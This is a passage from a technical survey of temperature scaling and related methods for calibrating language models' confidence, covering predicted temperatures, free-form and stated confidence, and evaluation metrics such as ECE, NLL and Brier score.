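A network trained on one model's hidden states can't take those of a larger model as input, because the vectors have a different length. Shen and colleagues instead ran the questions through Llama-2-Chat 7B and applied the predicted temperatures to the logits of the 13B and 70B versions, which improved calibration for both. The same approach worked when they applied temperatures predicted with FLAN-T5-XL to related models with 11 and 20 billion parameters. A developer can therefore train the network on a small model and use its temperatures on a larger one from the same family. This probably wouldn't work between unrelated models, whose logits can have very different scales even when their accuracy is similar.

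Thermometer trained on BIG-bench also improved calibration on MMLU, and vice versa. In most of these transfer tests, it had a lower error than a pooled temperature transferred the same way. The paper shows the results only as plots, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

The average ECE on MMLU fell sharply when the number of subjects used as training tasks rose from five to ten, and more slowly from there to 56. With five subjects, the network can find thousands of possible patterns in the hidden state but has only five examples of how temperatures differ between tasks.

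Thermometer worked better than an ordinary temperature fitted on the new subject's own labels when there were fewer than about 30 labelled questions, and worse when there were more. This fits the earlier worked example, in which temperatures fitted on 20 labels varied widely. The threshold of 30 excludes the thousands of labelled questions from other subjects that Thermometer had already used.

### Fitting the temperatures first

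An older method, from *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022), has separate stages. The paper worked with image classifiers and several labelled domains, such as photographs with different kinds of damage. The method first fits an ordinary temperature for each domain and assigns it to every image in that domain. It then uses linear regression to predict these temperatures from the classifier's internal features. For a new image, the regression's output is the temperature, so no domain label is needed.

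The table gives the average ECE of one classifier design, ResNet-50, on domains that Yu and colleagues left out of the fit.

| Images | No scaling | One pooled T | Predicted T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged photographs | 6.87% | 5.70% | 4.55% |
| Cells under a microscope | 26.22% | 13.78% | 5.25% |
| Landmarks | 11.36% | 10.75% | 9.76% |

The cell images are the most impressive case, since the regression was fitted on only four experiments and tested on 14 others. The damaged photographs were an easier test of generalisation, because the fit included the mildest and most severe damage and the new domains lay in between. Across the three datasets, the method beat the pooled temperature on more than half of the new domains and was slightly worse on the rest.

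Yu and colleagues also used the average rescaled confidence to estimate accuracy on each new domain. For the cell images, the estimate was off by 4.8 points on average, compared with 13.7 for a pooled temperature. A developer needs such an estimate when deciding whether to trust a model on a new task.

Regression on fitted temperatures treats each one as exact, however few labels were used to fit it. It also penalises an error of half a unit equally at every temperature, although such errors matter more at low temperatures. In the worked example, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowers confidence by 10 points, but raising it from 4 to 4.5 lowers it by only 3. Thermometer avoids both problems because its NLL loss depends on the predicted probabilities of the actual answers.

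The two papers differ on whether a linear predictor is enough. Yu and colleagues found that more flexible regressions did not significantly outperform a linear one. In Thermometer, replacing the network with a linear function raised the average ECE on MMLU from 7.8% to 10.2%, which is only slightly better than pooling. That linear version was still trained on the NLL, so the result doesn't directly test the older method on a language model.

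### Why averaging over a task helps

Shen and colleagues also tried giving each question its own predicted temperature. Averaging over the task gave small but consistent improvements. The way the network learns suggests a reason. The loss depends on the predictions only through their average, so its slope with respect to any one prediction is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \psi(h_i)} = \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{T}}$$

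This is the same for every question in the batch. If the model is overconfident on the batch as a whole, training pushes all 128 predictions up, including those for questions the model got right. The network can learn to tell hard tasks from easy ones, but this loss doesn't train it to distinguish questions by difficulty within a task. The differences between its predictions in a task are therefore mostly noise, which averaging removes.

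Training on one question at a time would change this, because each wrong answer would raise that question's temperature and each right answer would lower it. The researchers trained a version with a batch size of one. When they averaged its predictions at test time, the ECE was 8.3%, compared with 7.8% for batches of 128. Training on single questions therefore does little harm, but the experiment doesn't show whether the resulting temperatures would be useful without averaging. Comparing ECEs can't show this either, because the ECE can be zero even when the confidence is wrong on every question.

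The result doesn't contradict the gains that Xie and colleagues reported for token-adaptive temperatures. They trained ATS on general text with a different loss, and the single temperature they compared it with was a weak baseline. Shen and colleagues compared averaged and unaveraged outputs after training on labelled questions. For Llama-2-Chat 7B on MMLU, the ECE was 12.5% with ATS and 7.8% with Thermometer, but Thermometer had the advantage of labels from 56 closely related subjects. The image method of Yu and colleagues doesn't contradict the result either, because its training target is the same for every image in a domain, even though it uses a separate temperature for each image.

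### What a developer needs

The questions in a batch should be similar. The earlier model needs a temperature of 0.98 on well-known facts and 4.10 on obscure ones. If a batch contains equal numbers of both and the network predicts each temperature perfectly, the average is 2.54. But the best single temperature for the mixture is 2.12, so averaging makes the model about 7 points underconfident overall, in addition to the errors on each group. A service that receives questions on many subjects would have to sort them first. It doesn't need to wait for a large batch, since a single question worked well on MMLU, and it can update the average as more questions arrive.

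Thermometer also needs access to the model's hidden states, which rules out most commercial models. The only exception is a closed model with a smaller open relative, because the developer could try training Thermometer on the smaller model and applying it to the closed one. The method needs labelled training tasks that resemble the new one, preferably at least ten. Public benchmarks can supply these for exam-style questions, but a company sorting insurance claims may have few comparable datasets.

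When the base model is available, fitting the temperature to its probabilities avoids the need for training tasks. Luo and colleagues didn't compare DACA with methods that need labelled data and additional training, so it isn't clear which approach is more accurate.

### Predictors that don't output a temperature

In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to predict a precision curve for a mix of subjects from about 20 unlabelled questions. The curve gives the share of answers above each confidence threshold that are correct. To train the model, they built 20,000 random mixtures of subjects, such as 80% algebra and 20% virology, and computed the true curve for each from the labels.

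The program can convert this curve into corrected confidences. Suppose 60 answers have a confidence above 0.8, with a predicted precision of 90%, and 40 of those have a confidence above 0.9, with a predicted precision of 95%. The predicted number of correct answers is then 54 above 0.8 and 38 above 0.9. That leaves 16 correct answers among the 20 in between, so their corrected confidence is 80%. Unlike a temperature, such a curve can lower some confidences and raise others on the same task.

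| Average ECE on mixtures of MMLU subjects | PaLM 2 Large | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.3% | 10.9% |
| T fitted on 20 labelled questions | 7.9% | 12.0% |
| T fitted on all subjects | 6.3% | 9.9% |
| Predicted curve | 5.3% | 7.4% |

Fitting a temperature on 20 labels was worse than doing nothing, partly because Li and colleagues chose the temperature with the lowest ECE on those questions, and ECE is very noisy on so few. The predicted curve did better and used no labels from the mixture. But the MMLU test used new mixtures of subjects from the training data, which is easier than Thermometer's test on subjects absent from its training data. The training loss also penalises overestimates of precision five times as heavily as underestimates. This makes sense for deciding which answers to trust, but it biases the corrected confidences downwards. Li and colleagues left RLHF models,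 which are usually more overconfident, to future work.

*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) introduces CalibFormer, a predictor that uses the labelled examples in the prompt instead of hidden states. The language model predicts each example's label from the earlier examples, and CalibFormer uses the confidence and correctness of those predictions to predict the probability that the model's next answer is correct. Because CalibFormer needs only probabilities and labels, the same small network works with any model that outputs probabilities.

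They trained it on three models and ten tasks, then tested it on other models and tasks. The table gives the average ECE with randomly chosen examples in the prompt. Its middle column uses the better of two ways to fit a temperature on those examples.

| Model | No scaling | T fitted on the prompt's examples | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7% | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
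| Gemma 4 E4B | 20.9% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2% | 6.7% | 4.5% |

Dhar and colleagues also trained a version that outputs a temperature instead of a confidence. Its average ECE was 7.5%, compared with 5.4% for the standard version. The right confidence is probably easier to predict across models because it doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, whereas doubling the logits doubles the temperature needed. CalibFormer predicts the confidence and then searches for the temperature that produces it, which also rescales the probabilities of the other options.

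In another experiment, they added a numerical summary of each input's text, and the average ECE rose to 8.5% because the network memorised features of its ten training tasks. Hidden states also carry information about a question's subject, so Thermometer could memorise features of its training tasks too if it trained on only a few. Its sharp improvement between five and ten training subjects is consistent with that.

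*Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) adapts the language model itself to each new task. The method samples several responses to every unlabelled question and uses them in place of labels. The paper reports better accuracy and calibration on mathematical reasoning and factual questions, including for models already calibrated on a different domain. This needs much more computation than predicting a temperature.

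Thermometer seems to have had little independent testing on newer models. The published results come mainly from its own developers, who tested it on Llama 2 and FLAN-T5. Dhar and colleagues left it out because it depends on one model's hidden states and its scoring is ambiguous for labels that span several tokens. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* cites it but doesn't compare it with CALM. A developer with a current open model can repeat the test with little compute, since the language model has to run only once on each labelled question. Thermometer would need to beat the pooled temperature, which needs the same labels but no network.

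## Recalibrating free-form answers and stated confidence

Most of the temperatures discussed so far adjust probabilities over a few option letters. A free-form answer spans several tokens, so there is no single probability to adjust. A developer can apply a temperature to each token's distribution, to the distribution over whole answers, or to a confidence score computed first. The same temperature gives different results in each case.

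### Softening tokens and softening whole answers

Suppose a model's first token is A with 60% probability and B with 40%. Two equally likely endings can follow A, and only one can follow B, so there are three possible answers.

| Answer | Original | Each token, T = 2 | Whole answers, T = 2 | Each token, T = 0.5 | Whole answers, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first ending | 30% | 27.5% | 31.7% | 34.6% | 26.5% |
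| A, second ending | 30% | 27.5% | 31.7% | 34.6% | 26.5% |
| B | 40% | 44.9% | 36.6% | 30.8% | 47.1% |

At $T = 2$, softening each token brings the first token's probabilities closer to an even split, which raises B from 40% to 45%. A temperature above 1 has therefore made the model more confident in B, which was already the most probable answer. Softening whole answers lowers B to 37%. At $T = 0.5$, token-by-token scaling makes each A answer more probable than B. Whole-answer scaling can't change the order of the answers, because it raises every answer's probability to the same power.

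The two methods differ by one factor. Under whole-answer scaling, the probability of the first token $x_1$ is

$$p_T(x_1) \propto p(x_1)^{1/T} \sum_{\text{endings}} p(\text{ending} \mid x_1)^{1/T}$$

Token-by-token scaling leaves out the sum. For B the sum is 1 at every temperature, but for A it is 1.41 at $T = 2$ and 0.5 at $T = 0.5$. Scaling whole answers while generating them one token at a time would require a measure of how uncertain the rest of the text will be after each possible next token.

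Mattei and Loureiro point out that the exact calculation is impractical for language models, because it covers every possible text. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{102}$ texts of 20 tokens. But the calculation is easy if the possible answers form a short list. The program computes each answer's total probability, raises it to the power $1/T$ and renormalises over the list.

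### When a higher temperature lowers the entropy

For a single prediction, entropy always rises with temperature. Mattei and Loureiro show that this can fail for a text of just two tokens if the program scales each token separately. In their example, each token is 0 or 1, and the first is 1 with a probability of 51%. After a 1, the second token is also 1 with a probability of 51%. After a 0, it is 1 only 1% of the time. These are the entropies at four temperatures:

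| T | Chance that the first token is 1 | Entropy of first token | Average entropy of second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59.9% | 0.674 | 0.403 | 1.077 |
| 0.5 | 52.0% | 0.692 | 0.361 | 1.053 |
| 1 | 51.0% | 0.693 | 0.381 | 1.074 |
| 2 | 50.5% | 0.693 | 0.501 | 1.194 |

Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the total entropy because it makes the first token less likely to be 1, the token with the uncertain continuation. (The paper's explanation swaps the two tokens.) The drop is only about 2%, and it occurs at temperatures below 1. But if a model's original probabilities were those in the $T = 0.1$ row, raising its temperature from 1 to 5 would cause the same drop.

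### Training a model to scale whole answers

*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) approximates whole-answer scaling by training a second copy of the model. The copy learns from ordinary text, with each text $x$ weighted in proportion to $p(x)^{1/T-1}$, where $p$ is the original model's probability. In the A and B example at $T = 0.5$, the weights are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Multiplying them by the original probabilities gives 0.09, 0.09 and 0.16, which are the proportions of the whole-answer distribution.

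These weights vary greatly for long texts, so the method needs several approximations. At each position, the weight depends only on the text that follows, because the earlier text is already fixed. For GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, Shih and colleagues considered only the next eight tokens and capped very large weights. They also trained on web text instead of the model's own samples, assuming the two are similar.

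Shih and colleagues tested the result on 1,400 multiple-choice analogies. In one version of the test, three of the four options began with the same word, which should favour a method that looks ahead. With the token temperature at zero, training for a whole-text temperature of 0.95 raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-2 they tested from 29.0% to 31.7%. They describe this relative gain as a 10% improvement. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 27.5% to 23.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

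The method is meant to improve generated text, and there is little reason yet to use it for recalibration. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, its ECE was 17.4%, compared with 16.4% for ordinary scaling. Both used temperatures below 1, so the test doesn't show whether softening whole answers would help an overconfident model.

### Getting one confidence per answer

One common measure of confidence in an answer averages the token probabilities, usually as a geometric mean so that long answers don't automatically score lower. Temperature scaling divides each token's logits by $T$ before the averaging. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and gives each of the first five words 99% and "Canberra" 50%, with only one alternative at each position. The geometric mean is 88%. At $T = 2$, "Canberra" stays at 50%, and the mean falls to 82% only because the probabilities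 of the other five words fall, although the model was almost certain of them.

Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model whether its own answer is correct and use the probability of "True" or "Yes", as Shen and colleagues did when they tested Thermometer on reading comprehension. The temperature then divides the logits of two options, so everything about recalibrating letter answers also applies here. But with only two options, a temperature can't move a confidence across 50%. If a model gives its answers a 90% chance of being right and only 40% of them are, temperature scaling can bring its confidence close to 50% but not below it.

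The third common measure of confidence is the share of sampled answers in the largest group after a program groups them by meaning, as in the retest of Adaptive Temperature Scaling (ATS). The temperature is usually applied during sampling, so trying a new value requires drawing new samples. Changing the temperature can also change which group is largest, and therefore the model's answer and accuracy.

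Grouping by meaning complicates the comparison between tokens and whole texts. If the two A answers in the earlier example are different wordings of the same thing, the confidence in A is 60%. At $T = 2$, softening each token lowers it to 55%, but softening whole texts raises it to 63%, because both wordings count towards A. In this case, the distribution over meanings needs softening, which exact whole-text scaling doesn't do.

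Using few samples also inflates confidence. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more frequent answer makes up 62% of ten samples on average, and 56% of fifty. A temperature chosen to calibrate shares of ten samples partly corrects for this inflation, so it may be too high for fifty.

### One temperature or many for confidence in meaning

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling* that a single temperature was a simple and effective way to calibrate models' confidence in the meaning of their answers. The earlier comparison with ATS, in which the single temperature did better on questions the models answered from memory, comes from the longer 2026 version.

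Lamb and colleagues also tried six measures besides the share of samples, most of which use the probability of each sampled answer. The table shows the calibration error of three measures for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions. The mean-probability measure scores each group by the average of its answers' length-adjusted probabilities. The combined measure multiplies the group's share by all of those probabilities. The program then rescales the scores to add up to 1.

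| Measure | No scaling | One T | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of samples | 48.7% | 15.5% | 31.5% |
| Mean probability | 48.0% | 8.5% | 28.0% |
| Combined | 39.9% | 8.5% | 23.6% |

The single temperature performs best on all three. Fitting a temperature to the mean-probability measure leaves about half as much error as fitting one to the share of samples.

The best temperature for written answers depends on the confidence measure as well as on the model and the task. Lamb and colleagues fitted temperatures on the tokens of the reference answers, using several versions of the loss, and then kept the version with the best Brier score for each measure. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the selected temperatures ranged from 1.32 to 2.07 across measures. With the share of samples as the measure, the temperature was higher on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA for all three models: 2.00 against 1.26 for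 Llama, 2.41 against 1.80 for Qwen, and 1.70 against 1.18 for Ministral.

On SQuAD, where Llama was correct about 95% of the time before scaling, a fitted temperature of 1.38 worsened its Brier score from 0.051 to 0.067.

Lamb and colleagues scored answers fairly leniently. They checked up to four answers from the largest group and counted the model as correct if any of them matched the reference, which makes an overconfident model look somewhat less overconfident. The grouping seems reliable for short answers. They checked the groups for 100 questions and found 94% correct, with most of the mistakes splitting answers such as "I am not sure" into separate groups.

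### Why base models can be calibrated about meaning

Pretraining only teaches a model to predict the next token, so it isn't obvious that the shares of its sampled answers should match its accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* offers an explanation. Take all the questions on which the model's most common meaning has a probability $c$, and suppose that it is correct on a fraction $a$ of them. Now multiply the probability of every wording of that meaning by $e^{\tau}$ and renormalise. The average NLL changes by

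$$\log(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}) - \tau a$$

The slope of this expression at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$. If the model is 70% confident but 60% accurate, a slightly negative $\tau$ reduces the loss, and the best $\tau$ reduces it by about 0.023 per question. The loss is lowest at $\tau = 0$ exactly when confidence equals accuracy. The paper proves this equivalence in general, then assumes that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn.

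How easily the model can learn the improvement depends on whether it can estimate how likely each meaning is before it writes anything, because it has to start adjusting at the first token. It probably can for "What is the capital of France?" but probably can't for a mathematics problem that takes ten steps to solve.

The researchers tested the theory in more than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, drawing 50 samples per question at $T = 1$. As the theory predicts, base models of all sizes were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Preference tuning usually caused overconfidence. In the Zephyr family, the overconfidence appeared with DPO, not SFT, as He and colleagues had found on multiple-choice questions.

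On school mathematics, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident because their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. If that share is 60% and accuracy is close to 100%, the model needs a temperature below 1. Tuned models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on school mathematics but overconfident on harder, competition-style problems, so a single temperature can't correct both.

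The theory also suggests a way to test calibration without knowing the correct answers. The researchers trained a small add-on for several Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would give each final answer. Models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated. A developer could use this test to judge whether a base model is a suitable reference for a new kind of question, although the evidence comes from one family of models and one set of mathematics problems.

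### Scaling a confidence that the model writes down

Many commercial models don't return token probabilities, but a developer can still ask them to state a confidence. Changing the sampling temperature only changes how the program picks the digits. To recalibrate the number itself, the developer treats the logarithms of the stated probabilities as logits. For a single stated confidence $c$, the two options are that the answer is right or wrong, and the formula is

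$$c(T) = \frac{c^{1/T}}{c^{1/T} + (1-c)^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 2$, a stated 90% becomes 75%, because the odds fall from 9 to 3. Stated confidences of 50% and 100% stay the same at any temperature. If even one answer given with 100% confidence is wrong, the NLL is infinite, so the developer has to replace 100% with a value such as 99% before fitting. The value chosen affects the fitted temperature.

Stated probabilities must be converted to logarithms before they go into the softmax. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, examine what happens when this step is skipped. Since the stated probabilities all lie between 0 and 1, the results at $T = 1$ are far too even. With two options, a stated 100% becomes 73%, and with 60 options it becomes 4.4%. Fitting a temperature partly corrects this, but the fitted value is misleading. In one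 test on film reviews it was 0.31, which would normally indicate underconfidence, although the stated probabilities were overconfident.

Wang and colleagues asked three models to give each label a probability and then applied the correct formula. Each cell gives the ECE before and after scaling, with the fitted temperature in brackets.

| Task | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
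| Film reviews, 2 labels | 3.7% to 3.1% (1.12) | 5.2% to 1.0% (0.64) | 3.4% to 1.8% (1.39) |
| Emotions, 6 labels | 7.1% to 3.3% (1.26) | 7.8% to 3.9% (0.83) | 16.9% to 4.9% (1.75) |
| Requests to a voice assistant, 60 labels | 14.5% to 7.2% (1.53) | 11.1% to 7.8% (1.67) | 15.3% to 10.0% (1.65) |

The ECE fell in every case, but Claude 3 Sonnet needed a temperature below 1 on film reviews and above 1 on voice requests, so a temperature fitted on one wouldn't suit the other. On the emotions task, scaling halved its ECE but raised its NLL from 2.11 to 2.30. The temperature below 1 brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy but increased the NLL penalty for its confident mistakes.

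### Stated confidence against sampled answers

*Just Ask for Calibration* compares stated confidence with two of the other measures on factual questions. The researchers fitted a temperature for each measure by minimising NLL. These are the ECEs of GPT-3.5 before and after scaling:

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ (science exams) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers | 14.0% to 9.7% | 25.6% to 18.0% | 45.1% to 31.7% |
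| Asking whether its answer is true | 16.4% to 15.9% | 31.2% to 30.9% | 47.0% to 47.1% |
| Stated, with one guess | 6.8% to 7.6% | 23.4% to 8.4% | 38.9% to 25.6% |
| Stated, after listing two guesses | 5.0% to 5.3% | 13.2% to 5.0% | 36.1% to 11.5% |
| Stated, after listing four guesses | 5.4% to 5.7% | 6.5% to 5.1% | 20.3% to 18.9% |

The paper describes its ECE as an average of squared gaps, so these figures may not be comparable with those from other studies. In the table, stated confidence is better calibrated than the share of samples on all three datasets, before and after scaling. Asking the model for more than one guess usually helped, much as considering alternatives makes people less overconfident, but asking it to reason step by step first did not.

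Scaling hardly changed the answers to the true-or-false question. The researchers had no access to token probabilities, so they estimated this confidence from repeated samples too. Many of the estimates were probably exactly 0% or 100%, which no temperature can change. With real token probabilities, scaling might have worked better.

Stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than the share of samples but less useful. After scaling, Llama-2-Chat 70B's stated confidence with one guess had an ECE of 6.7% on TriviaQA, against 12.4% for the share of samples. But the share of samples had the better Brier score, 0.156 against 0.186, because it separated right answers from wrong ones better. GPT-4 showed the same pattern on TriviaQA, though its stated confidence had the better Brier score on the other two datasets. Comparing Brier scores as well as ECEs after scaling would help a developer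 choose between the two measures.

Temperature scaling can't make stated confidences useful if they contain little information. If a model's stated confidence is 90% for nearly every answer and about half its answers are right, the fit pushes the confidence in every answer towards 50%. One published fit to stated confidences gave a temperature of 47.9.

### Doubt expressed in words

Models can also state their confidence in phrases such as "almost certain" or "likely". *Just Ask for Calibration* converted such phrases to probabilities using a survey of 123 people. For GPT-4 on SciQ, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of these probabilities from 14.8% to 2.4%. Instead of using a survey, another method assigns each phrase the model's measured accuracy when it uses that phrase.

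A model's accuracy can be far from what its expressions of confidence suggest. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked nine GPT, Llama and Claude models 284 exam questions, using 49 different prompts. Answers that expressed certainty were right only 53% of the time, though this was higher than the 32% for answers that expressed doubt.

Preference tuning appears to discourage expressions of doubt. Base GPT-3 and Llama 2 models used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, and their RLHF versions did the reverse. An open reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. In the preference datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined, people slightly disfavoured answers that expressed doubt but did not particularly favour those that expressed certainty.

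Raising the sampling temperature is a poor remedy. Suppose a model begins 5% of its answers with "I'm not sure", whether or not it knows the answer. Doubling the temperature at that choice would raise the share to 19%, but the added "I'm not sure"s would be as likely to precede right answers as wrong ones. Recalibrating the probabilities behind the text doesn't change its wording.

Readers tend to take an unqualified answer as a confident one. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw only the opening words of an AI system's answers to difficult geography questions and decided whether to rely on each answer. They relied on unqualified openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. A developer who has calibrated a model's confidence therefore still has to show it to the user, either as a number or in wording that matches it.

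## Checking the result and recognising what temperature cannot repair

A search always returns some temperature, even when the calibration data are poor or the model's errors are of a kind that no temperature can correct. Six checks catch most of these problems:

1. On the calibration set, compare the NLL at the fitted temperature with the NLL at $T = 1$ and with $\ln K$, where $K$ is the number of options. It should exceed neither, because the search could have kept $T = 1$ or chosen a temperature high enough to give an even split.
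2. On separate test questions, compute the ECE before and after scaling, once with bins of equal width and once with bins that hold equal numbers of answers.
3. On the same questions, compute the NLL, the Brier score and the ranking score, which is the chance that a correct answer has a higher confidence than an incorrect one.
4. Compare average confidence with accuracy for each subject and question type.
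5. Refit the temperature on random resamples of the calibration set to see how much it varies.
6. Label a random sample of questions from actual use, and compare confidence with accuracy again.

The search for the temperature is worth checking even though it fits only one number. Berta and colleagues found that the code Guo and colleagues released for temperature scaling sometimes failed to reach the minimum. Over 1,365 experiments with classifiers for tabular data, that code raised the test NLL by 0.028 on average, while a working implementation of the same method lowered it by 0.015. The code's developers fixed the fault after Berta and colleagues reported it.

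*A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) follows part of this list by reporting the NLL, Brier score and 15-bin ECE before and after scaling. It uses only equal-width bins and doesn't analyse calibration class by class, so it could miss a problem confined to one class.

### How the ECE can mislead

An overconfident model puts most of its answers in the top bin, where opposite errors can cancel. Suppose half of a model's answers have 94% confidence and are right 99% of the time, while the other half have 99% confidence and are right 92% of the time. With 15 bins of equal width, all the answers fall in the top bin, and the ECE is only 1%. Two bins with equal numbers of answers separate the groups and give an ECE of 6%. However, equal-count bins can combine answers with very different confidences where answers are sparse.

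The weighting of the bins can also change which model appears better calibrated. In *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, Chidambaram and Ge (2023) compared a temperature-scaled classifier with one trained by Mixup, which blends pairs of training examples and their labels. On artificial data with two classes, the scaled classifier had the lower ECE, at 4% compared with 12% for Mixup. But on a second score, which they describe as an ECE with equal-weight bins, the scaled classifier had 31% and Mixup had 16%.

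That second score seems to give a nearly empty bin as much weight as a full one. When the two classes overlapped almost completely, the scaled classifier was nearly certain of its answers but right only about half the time. Its ECE was 47%, but the second score was 30%. A score that weighted bins by their number of answers couldn't be lower than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, which was about 47 points here.

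Some papers square the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them. Kumar and colleagues do this in their study of causal judgements, so their average ECE of 0.217 for the larger models' logit-based confidence corresponds to a typical gap of about 47 percentage points, not 22.

Even a correctly computed ECE can be close to zero if every answer gets the average accuracy as its confidence. Kumar and colleagues asked 12 tuned models about every ordered pair of variables in six published causal graphs. In the largest graph, Munin1, only 273 of the 34,410 pairs are direct causal links. When Llama 3.3 70B saw only the variables' names, its logit-based confidence had an ECE of 0.000 and a Brier score of 0.008. A model that answered "No" to every pair with 99.2% confidence would get the same scores. Llama's ranking score was 0.502, so its confidence was almost no help in identifying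 wrong answers.

### What the NLL and Brier score add

Berta and colleagues point out that the NLL and the Brier score are each the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after perfect recalibration. Recalibration can't reduce the refinement error, so if either score falls on the same test questions after scaling, calibration must have improved. This check doesn't depend on a choice of bins.

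This reasoning doesn't apply to comparisons between models, because a more accurate model can have a better Brier score despite worse calibration. A Brier score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If a model with accuracy $a$ gives every answer a confidence of $a$, its Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale is $a(1-a)$. At 99.2% accuracy that is 0.008, so Llama's apparently excellent score on Munin1 was no better than the baseline.

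A single question can also make the two scores disagree. If the correct option has a probability of 0.01%, that question adds 9.2 to the total NLL, or 0.046 to the average over 200 questions, but at most 0.005 to the average Brier score. A developer should read such questions before trusting the fit, since an error in the answer key would raise the temperature just as a real mistake by the model would.

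### Subgroups, intervals and questions from actual use

A temperature can give an ECE of zero overall and still be wrong for every subject, as in the earlier example of well-known and obscure facts. It is therefore useful to check calibration separately for groups in which the model might fail for different reasons. Kumar and colleagues divided the pairs with no direct link from the first variable to the second into three types. The models wrongly answered "Yes" for 40.0% of pairs in which the first variable affects the second only through others, 36.0% of pairs in which the direct link runs the other way, and 28.2% of the remaining pairs. This last type makes up 92% of the total, so an overall average would mostly hide the two harder types.

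Small groups produce false alarms. Among 20 subjects, about one will fall outside its 95% range by chance even if the model is perfectly calibrated on all of them, so it is worth confirming a suspicious result on new questions before fitting a separate temperature for that subject.

In the resampling check, known as the bootstrap, a program draws as many questions as the calibration set contains, with repeats allowed, and refits the temperature. After about 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the fitted values gives an interval for $T$. If the model made only three errors on 100 questions, about 5% of the resamples contain no errors and give a fitted $T$ of zero, so the interval starts at zero. When several questions share a reading passage, the program should resample whole passages, because treating the questions as independent makes the interval too narrow. Even a narrow interval applies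 only to questions like those in the calibration set.

Developers can test a temperature on questions from actual use to see whether changes in subject or prompt have made it unsuitable. The sample needs to be random, because labelling only the answers that users complained about, or only those with low confidence, would make accuracy look too low. The result no longer applies once the developer changes the model or its prompt template.

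### With two options, the ranking stays the same

With two options, scaling leaves the ranking of a model's answers by confidence unchanged, because confidence depends only on the lead of the top logit:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{lead}/T}}$$

An answer with a larger lead has a higher confidence at any temperature.

In Kumar and colleagues' scaling test, raising the temperature affected the calibration of Gemma 4 31B more than that of Qwen2.5-72B, but the ranking scores of both models stayed nearly the same. The scores shouldn't have changed at all under the formula, so any small differences probably come from rounding, which can turn confidences very close to 100% into ties.

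Measuring confidence by agreement across five differently worded prompts may rank answers better than using logits. For the larger models, the average ranking score was 0.77 for agreement and 0.58 for logits. Keeping only the links with at least 80% agreement cut the number of predicted links by 44.7% and raised the share that were correct from 25.0% to 33.1%. The evidence is still limited, since agreement's advantage was not statistically significant over six graphs.

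A bad score sometimes points to a fault in how the confidence was measured. On a graph of liver disease, Qwen2.5-72B's logit-based confidence had a squared-gap ECE of 0.003 when the prompt gave only variable names and 0.950 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Only 123 of the 4,830 pairs in that graph are direct links, so always answering "Yes" with complete certainty would also give 0.950. Yet the confidence the model stated in its written replies to the same prompt had an ECE of 0.001. The logits probably came from a point in the text where the model was not yet giving its answer. Raising the temperature could lower these confidences no further than 50%, but "Yes" was right only 2.5% of the time.

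### With more options, temperature can reorder questions

With three or more options, confidence depends on the lead over every rival. If the top logit is $g_j$ above rival $j$, then

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-g_j/T}}$$

Two questions with four options each can change places:

| Question | Leads over the three rivals | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
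| First | 3.2, 3.2, 3.2 | 0.891 | 0.49 |
| Second | 2, 12, 12 | 0.881 | 0.65 |

The two confidences are equal at a temperature of about 1.09, and above that the second question ranks higher. Confidence depends mostly on the closest rival at low temperatures, and on how far the top logit is above the average of all the logits at high temperatures. Two very weak rivals lower that average a great deal.

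Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the same formula and a similar example, but argue that temperature reorders only a "vanishingly small" subset of inputs. They count the inputs that tie exactly at one temperature. But two questions swap order if they tie at any temperature between 1 and the fitted one, which could happen much more often.

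Reordering matters when a program uses confidence to make decisions. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) concerns networks that can stop computing once their confidence is high enough. In its example, three images rank A, B, C by confidence at $T = 1$, but B, A, C at $T = 0.3$ and A, C, B at $T = 3$. The new order may be better or worse, so *A Controlled Audit* reports its ranking measure before and after scaling.

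### A temperature of 47.9

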